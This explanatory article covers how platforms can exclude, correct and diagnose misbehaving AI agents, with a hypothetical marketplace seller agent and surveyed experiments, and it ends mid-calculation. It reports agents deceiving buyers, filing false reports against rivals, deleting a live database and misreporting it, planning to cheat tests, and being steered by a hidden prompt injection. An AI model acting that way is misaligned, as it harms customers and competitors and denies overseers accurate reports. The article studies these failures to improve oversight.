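# Excluding or Correcting Misbehaving AI Agents on Shared Platforms

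## What exclusion and correction mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. In most current agents, a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, chooses each step. The person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its instructions is its operator, and the company that trained the model is the developer. Agents increasingly work alongside agents that other people run. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) mentions marketing agents that compete for attention on social media, and MoltBook, a platform where individuals deploy personal agents that interact. Agents also work in online retail. Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, any AI agent that accesses the company's seller services must identify itself as automated, follow an Agent Policy and stop access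 if Amazon asks.

When an agent breaks the rules, the platform, meaning the shared environment and whoever sets and enforces its rules, can exclude it by limiting or ending its access to the platform or to its partners, temporarily or permanently. Alternatively, someone can correct the agent by changing it so that it stops misbehaving. Human groups have long faced a similar choice about members who cheat, but an AI agent has several parts, and different parties usually control them.

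### A marketplace with 1,000 sellers

In a hypothetical online marketplace with 1,000 seller agents and several hundred operators, one seller, agent S, sells phone cases and writes its own listings. The product data S receives doesn't list the cases' material, but S advertises them as silicone. Buyers who filter for silicone find S's cases, honest sellers lose those sales, and some buyers return the cases.

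The marketplace is invented, but AI models have behaved this way in experiments. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) compared the sales pitches of an ordinary model with those of a version trained to win sales. For a case whose description never mentioned silicone, the ordinary model made no claim about the material, while the trained version wrote "silicone". *Toolflation* (2026) summarises several experiments in simulated markets where sellers advertise high quality and ship low quality, or claim features the product lacks, even when instructed to be honest. When models have an incentive to lie but no instruction to, some deceive the customers they serve and others almost never do.

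### The layers behind agent S

Anyone carrying out the instruction "Ban S" has to decide what "S" covers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, which stays the same until someone retrains it; the configured agent (its instructions, persona and tools); the running process, which may last minutes; and the authority that a person or company has delegated to the agent. A marketplace also has to consider accounts and the parties behind the agent. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 sellers run on the same model as S, and S's operator runs twelve sellers in all.

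| Layer | What it is for S | Excluding it | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | The process writing listings right now | Stop the process; the operator can start another in seconds | Send it feedback, or restart it |
| Account | The seller name, login and sales record | Suspend or close it; S itself stays as it was | Take down the false listings; the next one may be just as false |
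| Instructions, memory and tools | The prompt to outsell rivals, stored notes, the listing tool | Revoke the listing tool | Rewrite the prompt, edit the notes, repair the product data |
| Model | The weights, the numbers learned in training | Refuse every agent on this model; 399 other sellers go too | Retrain it; all 400 sellers may change |
| Operator | The firm that runs S | Ban the firm; eleven other sellers go too | Get the firm to change how it instructs and checks its agents |
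| Developer | The company that trained the model | Refuse all its models | Get the company to change how it trains |

The word "silicone" could have come from more than one of these layers. It may have come from the instructions. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) pressured merchant agents with prompts such as one warning that omitting any attribute a top competitor lists "loses you the sale" and advising the agent to ignore generic disclaimers. If S's operator wrote something like that, the remedy starts with the operator. A broken data feed that mixes up two products would produce the same listing without any dishonesty. If the tendency is in the model's weights, as in *Moloch's Bargain*, a milder prompt may not change it.

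The layers can also change separately over time. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that a user can move an agent from a laptop to a server, swap its model for another and still treat it as the same agent. If S changed models but kept its name, memory and unfinished orders, neither banning nor retraining the old model would affect S.

Accounts and agents don't always correspond one to one. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which programs use like passwords. Revoking a shared key blocks every agent that uses it.

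### Degrees of exclusion

The mildest measures are to show S to fewer buyers or keep it away from expensive orders. The marketplace can also limit how often S posts, for example to five listings a day where it used to post five hundred. It can suspend S for a month or ban it permanently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a similar scale for agents that secretly coordinate. Under "soft exclusion" the agent keeps working, but in a restricted or probationary market with closer scrutiny. "Hard exclusion" removes it for a fixed time or number of interactions, and permanent debarment is for severe or repeated violations.

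Idowu and colleagues list capability limits separately, such as cutting off a communication channel or a tool. The marketplace could stop S from editing product attributes but still let it set prices and ship orders. This also counts as exclusion, because S loses access but is not itself changed.

Quarantine applies the same restrictions without a finding of guilt, to hold an agent back while someone looks for the cause of the problem. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes it for a knowledge base that many agents write and review together. An agent with random, scattered errors probably has a software fault, so the system reduces its voting weight and puts its contributions in a low-priority queue, but does not escalate its penalties. If nobody repairs the agent in time, the usual escalating penalties apply. Johnson's simulation did not test any of these sanctions.

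Shops already use much of this range with agents that browse and buy. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, reports that Amazon blocks external shopping agents entirely, Target lets them browse in some instances, and Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. These disputes are more about who may have access at all than about punishing one agent for one offence. They also show that a blocked agent can still reach a shop's listings indirectly. After Muse, Meta's assistant, lost access to eBay, it sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings.

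### Degrees of correction

The lightest correction is a message telling S that this case is not silicone and to change the listing. The message enters S's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output, and S may well comply, but the model's weights stay the same. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with a made-up example. A language model told that Google's new chief executive is Costin Bădică will write him a suitable letter of welcome, but it won't use that information when the next user asks who runs Google. S can likewise fix one listing and then repeat the claim in a new session.

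New instructions last longer, because the model reads them at the start of every session until someone edits them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* used several wordings, including a polite request, a strict prohibition, a warning about lost reputation and an appeal to the conscience of "an ethical merchant". Stored memory can have a similar effect. Ada, the agent in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), runs on a commercial model with no memory of its own between sessions, and outside software inserts a document with eleven explicit values into each session. Someone correcting Ada could start by editing that document.

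Software repair changes the code around the model. S's operator might fix the data feed, or add a check that compares every claimed attribute with the product record before a listing goes out. Retraining changes the model's weights. Bădică and colleagues describe it as the closest thing to changing what a model believes, but also as costly, complex and inefficient. It is the only form of correction that affects every agent running on the retrained model.

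### Who can do what

The marketplace controls accounts, listings and the tools it provides, and it can send S feedback. It usually can't read S's prompt, let alone alter its weights. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse altogether, a change that needed Meta's cooperation. Amazon then blocked Muse on its own.

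A platform can also change its own systems. The Verge found that Muse could tie up items on The RealReal, a secondhand fashion site, by repeatedly adding them to a shopping cart. According to Apetrei, the site updated its bot system after the report.

S's operator can rewrite the prompt, repair the tools, switch models or pause S, but the marketplace first has to find the operator, which can be difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that tools for tracing an agent's identity and authority were at too early a stage to tell whether they would work at scale.

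The developer can retrain the model but is poorly placed to judge every local rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) notes that what suits a comedy forum does not suit a company's technical support forum, and that part of the standard depends on a community's memory of how it handled earlier disruptions. Similarly, one marketplace might treat "silicone" as a strict claim about material, while another accepts it as trade slang for anything soft and rubbery. Retraining for the first marketplace could make agents needlessly strict on the second.

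All this changes when one company trains the model, runs the agents and owns the platform. It can exclude S and retrain it on the same day without having to persuade an outside operator.

### Three ways a response can work

A response to S's false claims may work by deterrence, which means making the expected cost of misbehaviour exceed the gain. If a false claim earns *g*, the marketplace catches it with probability *p*, and a caught seller loses *L*, then the claim stops paying when

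*p* × *L* > *g*.

With a gain of $200 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $2,000 to deter misconduct. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) casts doubt on whether an AI agent will make this calculation, since AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, which fines and imprisonment rely on. Building in such values could backfire, because an agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that cares about its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown.

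Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think agents can respond to incentives without any of that. They argue that a penalty only has to interfere with a goal the agent already has, and the agent has to learn of it. S is instructed to make sales and would lose sales if suspended, so a competent S should avoid suspension. This seems right, but it assumes that S connects the penalty with its next listing. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in an experiment and kept offending.

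Deterrence can also work on people. An operator who could lose a deposit can weigh that risk even if S cannot. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) suggests that punishing an AI system might deter developers by making public the standard people expect of AI.

Incapacitation removes the ability to misbehave. If S has no listing tool, it cannot post false listings, whether or not it detects the loss. The protection lasts only as long as the restriction holds. Johnson calls this containment and counts rate limits as a partial form of it, because S can still do harm, but more slowly.

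The remaining possibility is a changed disposition, where S could still write "silicone" but no longer does. Correction usually aims at this, but exclusion and correction do not each work through a single mechanism. A month's suspension incapacitates S for the month, deters if the operator minds the lost income, and changes S's disposition only if someone uses the month to fix the prompt. The operator's attribute check is a correction, but it works by incapacitation, because it keeps false claims from reaching a buyer even if the model still produces them. Some agents learn from a numerical reward as they operate. Idowu and colleagues include deductions from that reward among their sanctions, and these deductions also train the agent.

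### Where agents differ from people

Much of what we know about punishment comes from punishing people, who remember it, but many AI agents don't. Johnson notes that an agent sanctioned in one round may have no awareness of the sanction in the next, and concludes that the system has to enforce penalties as access controls rather than rely on the agent to learn from them. Some agents do remember, however. The seller agents in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) keep a persistent memory of market history and their own results, and can adapt from round to round. Whether S remembers a sanction depends on how its operator built it.

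Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone who holds a model's weights can run many instances of it at once, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the model to particular hardware. Arbel and colleagues use a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why this makes sanctions difficult. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the problem is worse, because Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty carries on. Sanctions work only if they take the twins' goals into account, treating the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. If S's operator runs a copy of S under another seller name, and both copies exist to sell the same stock of phone cases, suspending one mostly moves its sales to the other.

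A banned agent is also harder to recognise than a person expelled from a town, because it can return under a new account unless the platform ties accounts to something difficult to obtain. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", which has one per cent of its parameters changed and a clean reputation. They consider it an open question how much an agent must change to count as a new one.

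Finally, one model may run thousands of agents. Human sellers who cheat each have their own reasons, but the 400 sellers on S's model share the same weights. If the fault lies in those weights, S may only be the first seller the marketplace caught, and banning it leaves 399 others with the same tendency. Retraining could reach all of them, including sellers that had never posted a false claim, and clumsy retraining might make those sellers worse. Johnson also warns that agents on the same model do not give independent opinions, so a panel of reviewers that shares S's model may apply the same standard as S for what counts as silicone.

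## Checking an accusation and finding its cause

A marketplace with 1,000 seller agents can't read every listing closely, so it will usually learn about agent S from a complaint. A buyer might return a phone case that turns out not to be silicone, or a rival seller might notice the claim in the listing. The rival may be the better informant because it already watches competing listings, but it also gains if S is removed. Once complaints can get a seller removed, any seller can use them to hurt its competitors, so the marketplace has to check each complaint before acting on it.

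### False reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt studied this problem in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three simulated environments. In one, agents advertised products on a social network, and 64 simulated users each voted for their favorite post. In another, chatbot services competed in pairs to answer the same request, and a small panel picked the winner. In the third, agents fished in a lake from a shared stock that regrew each round but collapsed if they took too much. The rules came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Any agent could report any other, giving a reason. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

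Half of the agents in each run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created them in two ways. In some runs, the bad agents used a model fine-tuned (trained further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples concerned advertising, fishing or reporting. The good agents in those runs used the same model, fine-tuned on good advice and secure code instead. In other runs, a prompt made the bad agents aggressive. The mildest version told them to win at all costs, a stronger one hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and the strongest explicitly told them to file reports for that purpose.

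The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones in all three environments. On the social network and in the chatbot contest, a much larger share of their reports was false than of the good agents' reports. One bad agent explained that it would report a rival with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Only bad agents reasoned this way explicitly. When the platform removed every reported agent in these two environments, it lost good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

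On the lake, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because the agents had different incentives there. An advertiser benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, but a fishing agent benefits most when the greediest harvesters are removed, and those are the rule-breakers. If that's right, a complaint about S from another phone-case seller should count for less than the same complaint from a seller of garden hoses. They suggest weighing reports this way but did not test it.

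Agents with aggressive prompts were less discerning. Even the mildest of these prompts led them to file false reports all over the lake, and most agents were gone within three rounds. The fine-tuning result also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and false reports increased when Ye and Steinhardt doubled the bad training data to 20,000 examples. Adding competitors made no clear difference.

### Five ways to handle a report

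Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
- Checked has a small language model read the accused agent's last three rounds of actions along with the reporter's reason. It removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again next round.
- Backfire runs the same check, but removes the reporter if the report fails it.
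- RepVote keeps a score for each reporter, based on how many of its past reports passed the check. A report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused, and the check runs only once that total reaches a threshold.
- EscRepVote works like RepVote, except that each further false report lowers the reporter's score by more than the last.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of rule-breakers each one removed and the share of rule-abiding agents it removed by mistake (false positives). Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve. The normalized AUC is the area under that curve divided by the area that random removals would give over the same range, so 1 is no better than chance and higher is better.

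| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social network | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social network | Given a hint about reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social network | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
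| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint about reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Given a hint about reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
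| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Naive scored below 1 in five of the twelve settings, so picking agents at random would have worked better there. Even a very small checking model did better in almost every setting.

Backfire had the best score in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at or demanded abuse. Agents with those prompts file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. But against the fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, which is worse than chance. Honest agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the checking model sometimes rejects correct ones. In both cases, Backfire removes the honest agent that filed the report.

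EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of them. A false report never removes the agent that filed it, but does reduce that agent's influence next time. A platform that doesn't know what sort of bad agents it has should probably choose EscRepVote, as Ye and Steinhardt conclude.

These scores measure how well a mechanism picks its targets but not how quickly it acts, and in several settings EscRepVote removed bad agents more slowly than some of the others. The simulations also had far more bad agents than most platforms would, and when bad agents are rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 sellers cheat, and that the marketplace checks everyone with a test that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest sellers. It would flag 16 cheats and 49 honest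 sellers. The checking model also reads the reporter's stated reason, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test reasons written to mislead it. All five mechanisms assume that the platform running them is honest.

### Scoring the reporter

The reporter's score is simple enough to work out by hand. If an agent has filed *v* valid reports and *f* false ones, its score is

score = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + penalty)

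with α = 2 and β = 1. These starting values work like two valid reports and one false report that the agent never filed, and they give a newcomer a score of 2/3. The penalty depends on *f*. With equal weights it is just *f*. With a heavier weight on false reports it is *k* × *f*, where *k* = 3. With an escalating weight, the first false report costs 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on.

Take a rival of S that has filed five valid reports and five false ones:

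- Equal weights, as in RepVote: (2 + 5) / (2 + 1 + 5 + 5) = 7/13 = 0.54
- Heavier weight on false reports: (2 + 5) / (2 + 1 + 5 + 15) = 7/23 = 0.30
- Escalating weight, as in EscRepVote: (2 + 5) / (2 + 1 + 5 + 45) = 7/53 = 0.13

A check runs only when the suspicion total reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. If the reports come from agents like this rival, it takes two under equal weights, three under the heavier weight and six under the escalating one.

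The differences grow with the number of reports. An agent can raise its score with true reports so that it can later file false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. An agent that files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 2/3 or above can make 100 of them false under equal weights, 42 under the heavier weight and 9 under the escalating one.

Escalation has a drawback that the simulations, at 15 rounds, were too short to show properly. The formula penalizes lies and honest mistakes alike, so it also lowers the scores of honest agents that report a lot. A seller with 95 valid reports and 5 mistaken ones scores 0.68, just above the threshold. After 190 valid reports and 10 mistaken ones, the same seller is still right 95% of the time, but its score has fallen to 0.54. Letting old mistakes expire would help, but it would also let liars clear their records by waiting.

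### Why naming the culprit is not enough

If the check confirms that S made a false claim, the marketplace knows which seller did it but not what went wrong. An experiment with teams of AI agents suggests that knowing which agent misbehaved is not very useful by itself. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 episodes of a cooking game in which four agents have three minutes to make and serve as many soups as they can while chatting with each other. In three quarters of the episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave, which it did about 30% of the time. Depending on its instructions, it promised to do one job and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

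The teammates nearly always identified the bad agent, naming it in 90% of episodes when it broke promises, 88% when it took over jobs and 97% when it misplaced ingredients. They less often described the problem in the same message, as in "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes". They did so in 61% of episodes with the promise-breaker, and those teams recovered most clearly. When the agent misplaced ingredients, they did so in only 31% of episodes, and the teams hardly recovered at all. In 64 of the 90 episodes with misplaced ingredients, the teammates repeated the same request, such as asking for a tomato slice, without adding any information.

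Heo and colleagues call this recovery "correction", but it consisted of the rest of the team reorganising, for instance by doing the bad agent's job themselves. The researchers had set the bad agent's behaviour in advance, so nothing its teammates said could change it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a diagnosis makes an agent easier to repair.

The link between diagnosis and recovery also comes mostly from comparing different kinds of misbehaviour, and one kind was both the hardest to diagnose and the most damaging. Within each kind, teams that named the culprit and diagnosed the problem served only 0.2 to 0.5 more soups than the average for all teams that named the culprit.

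In half of the episodes, Heo and colleagues told the agents to watch more closely, identify who was causing a breakdown and confront that agent. When ingredients were misplaced, this raised the average from 2.7 soups to 4.8. In teams with no bad agent, it cut the average by 37.5%, from 8.0 to 5.0, because agents mistook ordinary delays for somebody's failure and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. The drop is more worrying than the gain is reassuring for a marketplace where most sellers are honest.

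### Four possible causes

S's false claim may have come from a faulty data feed, the operator's orders, a disposition of the model, or manipulation by a third party. These causes need different remedies. If a third party manipulated S, a ban would punish S's operator for what someone else did. Repairing the data feed would not correct a tendency in the model's weights.

Manipulation is often prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A supplier could hide a line in its product page that tells any AI agent to describe the case as silicone. Manipulation can also happen without instructions. S might read the best-selling listings, see "silicone" everywhere and copy it.

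In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated 104 agents discussing a financial crisis and had some of them hold an extreme view throughout. The group's average answers moved by 2.80 points on a seven-point scale with one such agent, and by 2.83 with ten. Chen and colleagues measured these changes from a survey taken before the agents had talked, so some of the movement may have come from discussing a crisis, with or without an extremist. The results could also mean that a single bad example spreads very easily.

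There are well-known cases outside online markets of misbehaviour caused by the operator's orders and by the model's disposition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions that in May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The previous month, OpenAI had released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial. If the developer itself is unsure what changed its model's behaviour, a marketplace is unlikely to be able to work it out from listings.

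Several causes can also act together. If a supplier's hidden instruction fools S, the supplier is to blame, but perhaps so is the operator, who let S read supplier pages without filtering them. Ezell and colleagues therefore describe a chain in which problems in how people built the agent and in its surroundings lead to a mistake in what it notices, understands or decides. A remedy can break the chain in more than one place.

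To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools, according to Ezell and colleagues. The logs could include the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, an agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But training a model not to write such things down can teach it to hide them. The operator and developer have most of this evidence, while the marketplace mainly sees listings.

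The marketplace has the advantage of seeing many sellers. S shares a model with 399 others and an operator with eleven. If the operator's other sellers also invent materials, and sellers on the same model under different operators don't, the operator's instructions or data are the likely cause. If sellers on that model exaggerate regardless of operator, the model becomes a more likely cause. If the false claims appear only on products from one supplier, that supplier's pages are worth reading. These comparisons aren't conclusive, since an operator's sellers may share a supplier as well as a prompt, but the marketplace can make them without anyone's permission.

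### Rebuilding the incident

A stronger test is to recreate the situation with and without the suspected cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) did this for publicly reported accidents with AI agents. In one of them, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. According to the report, the underlying problem was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang and colleagues built two otherwise identical copies of the setup. In one, running the software's tests would wipe the live database, and in the other the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it.

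They define the effect of a suspected cause as

effect = Pr(harm with the cause present) − Pr(harm with the cause removed)

which for the shared database is about 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Across 108 such reconstructions, five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause, and in at most 1% without it.

For S, the marketplace and the operator could run a copy of the agent on the same phone case, comparing its behavior with the correct and the corrupted product record, and then with and without the prompt to outsell rivals. They would have to repeat each test many times because a model's choices vary from run to run. If S behaves well in all of 15 runs, its true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 20%, or about 11% after 30 clean runs. The original logs would still matter, because a reconstruction can show that a cause can produce the harm but can't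 prove that it did so on the day.

Of the 72 reconstructed incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as the shared database. So it makes sense to check the data feed before looking for a saboteur. I would not extend this to sellers in general, though.

 A coding agent gains nothing by deleting a database, whereas a seller that exaggerates makes more sales.

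Wang and colleagues also compared each of the 253 incident records they collected with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or the name of a model, and found that the sources contradicted two. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

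Once an investigator has found the cause, the fix can be simple. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the specific hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for one of them. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%.

Asking S why it wrote "silicone" is a poor substitute for these checks. The Replit agent misreported what it had done, which is why Wang and colleagues had a program inspect the database itself. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without permission after reading ordinary technical material. Afterwards, the same model described the event as either a mere failure to finish a task or a policy violation, depending on how the investigators questioned it. The paper covers a single incident and leaves open whether the material caused the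 behaviour. It recommends putting structured questions to an agent instead of relying on whatever explanation it volunteers.

### Quarantine while the cause is unknown

S can go on posting listings during an investigation. The marketplace could quarantine S until the investigation ends, as Johnson proposes in *Deliberative Curation* for agents that seem faulty rather than hostile. Duplicate submissions, formatting errors and random votes suggest a malfunction. A systematic bias that depends on the quality of the material, such as regularly voting down good contributions, suggests hostility. Hostility leads to penalties ranging from a warning, through rate limits and lost privileges, to a ban.

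An operator who knows that an agent is faulty can also request quarantine directly. Johnson limits how long quarantine can last because an unrepaired agent would keep wasting reviewers' time. At higher penalty levels, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause, fix and restart the agent. If a later diagnosis shows that an agent was broken all along, the platform can revise its earlier judgement.

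For S, whether the errors favour the seller may be a more useful test than whether they are random. A feed that mixes up products should sometimes cost S money, by listing a real silicone case as plastic. A seller that lies to increase sales will make only errors that favour it. But this test can also fail. If the feed fills every empty field with "silicone", an innocent fault will look the same as dishonesty. An agent that a supplier has manipulated will also look hostile, because its errors benefit someone. And an operator who knows the test could have a dishonest agent make some random mistakes, so that it gets quarantine instead of a penalty until the time limit runs out.

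There is no evidence yet on how well this works. Johnson simulated 100 agents, ten of them broken, for 500 rounds, and repeated this 30 times in each of two scenarios. No agent reached even the lowest penalty, and switching the penalties off gave identical results. Either the reputation system had already taken influence away from the broken agents, or the thresholds were too lenient; Johnson thinks both may be true. The paper also lists rates of 3.3% and 6.8% for honest or broken agents wrongly sanctioned, which is hard to reconcile with no agent having been penalized. Johnson did not test separately whether quarantine helped the broken agents. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations don't provide this evidence either, because removal was the only penalty they used.

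## Blocking harmful actions, and whether penalties deter AI agents

While agent S is in quarantine, the marketplace can decide how to handle future false claims from any seller. It could block such claims, for example with a listing form that accepts "silicone" only if the product record lists that material. Or it could let sellers write what they like and penalise those who lie.

The deterrence condition, *p* × *L* > *g*, treats the chance of getting caught as one number. That chance has two parts, because someone has to report the false claim and the marketplace then has to prove it. If *r* is the chance of a report and *q* is the chance of proving a reported claim, a penalty *L* deters a claim that earns *g* when

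*r* × *q* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose a false claim earns S $200, buyers report one false claim in five, and the marketplace can prove half of what they report. The penalty then has to exceed $2,000 to deter S. Even if the marketplace could prove every reported claim, the penalty would have to exceed $1,000, because buyers still wouldn't report four out of five false claims.

### Refusing crimes in a simulated town

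David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin compared blocking with punishment in *Guardrails Between Agents*, using 79 runs of a simulated town. They modelled the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which all ten agents running on a Grok model died within four days. Their town also had ten agents, all running on a newer Grok model, and each had a written profile of its character and aims. Every game hour, each agent took a turn and could use 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and working. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings.

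CoordX, the protocol under test, stores every action as a digitally signed entry in a shared record and can refuse an entry that breaks a rule. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol, and all three designed the part that applies rules, so they have a stake in the results. To limit this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses before each study and published every run.

The first study had 21 runs, each lasting three game days. Runs without enforcement averaged 12.3 crimes. When every action was signed but none was refused, the average was 8.7, which is not a meaningful difference given how much the runs varied. When the protocol refused all four crime tools, the agents attempted 87 crimes but committed none. This follows from the design, because a refused action is never carried out. In one of the three runs with blocking, seven agents still died because they ran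 out of energy.

An agent called Anchor kept trying after being blocked, and made 73 of the 87 attempts. In other runs, the protocol capped the number of each type of crime and always enforced the cap. But in one of those runs, agents that had reached the cap on intimidation switched to punching.

Similarly, if the marketplace locks the material field, seller S might write "soft silicone feel" in the free-text description instead. CoordX can check which tool an agent calls and what it enters in a fixed field, but it can't judge whether a permitted message misleads the reader. So blocking suits claims that the marketplace can check against a record.

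Blocking can also hinder honest agents. A seller of real silicone cases couldn't list them properly if the product record were blank. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure this effect, and they removed only tools whose use was a crime by definition. They do cite CaMeL, a system that restricts what an agent can do after reading untrusted material. It solved 77% of a set of test tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

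### Punishing crimes afterwards

In the second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave the agents a reason to offend by making each punch or act of intimidation earn 80 points of Influence, a score that determined an agent's pay for work. When the town used punishment, agents could still commit crimes, but a victim or witness could report the crime, and the offender lost Influence if the report was proven.

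The researchers tried two kinds of proof, witnesses and a signed record. With witnesses, a report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales clear up the same crime, which is 48.6% of the time for intimidation and 6.5% for arson. With the signed record, every true report succeeded. The agents' prompts described the enforcement truthfully.

| Study and condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
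|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Second, punishment with witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Second, punishment with signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Second, crimes refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third, punishment with witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Third, punishment with signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

Each row adds up five runs, which lasted three game days in the second study and two in the third.

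In the second study, agents committed more crime with punishment than without it. This was a poor test of deterrence, because agents could report crimes only at the police station and few of them went there. In the third study, they could report from anywhere, and they reported about one crime in three. The town proved 92% of reports with the signed record and 42% with witnesses. Agents committed less crime with the signed record in four of the five pairs of runs.

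None of this stopped Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents offended again after a median of one game hour, about how long an agent waits for its next turn. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime by the same agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a drawback. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, so reporting carried a risk.

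The other nine agents may have been easier to deter. In the second study, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witnesses and 9 with the signed record. They can't have learned much from experience, since the town proved only 28 reports in the ten runs with punishment. They may have been responding to the prompt, which in the signed-record runs included the statement that "a reported crime is always proven". The study can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. The drop could also be chance, because each condition had only five runs and the results varied widely. In one pair of runs with the same starting conditions, there were 123 crimes with the signed record and 21 with witnesses.

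### Why crime still paid

Hyland-Wood and colleagues worked out the expected cost of intimidation in the third study. A proven report cost the offender 210 Influence, and agents reported about 33% of crimes:

- Signed record: 0.33 × 1 × 210 = 69
- Witnesses: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 = 34

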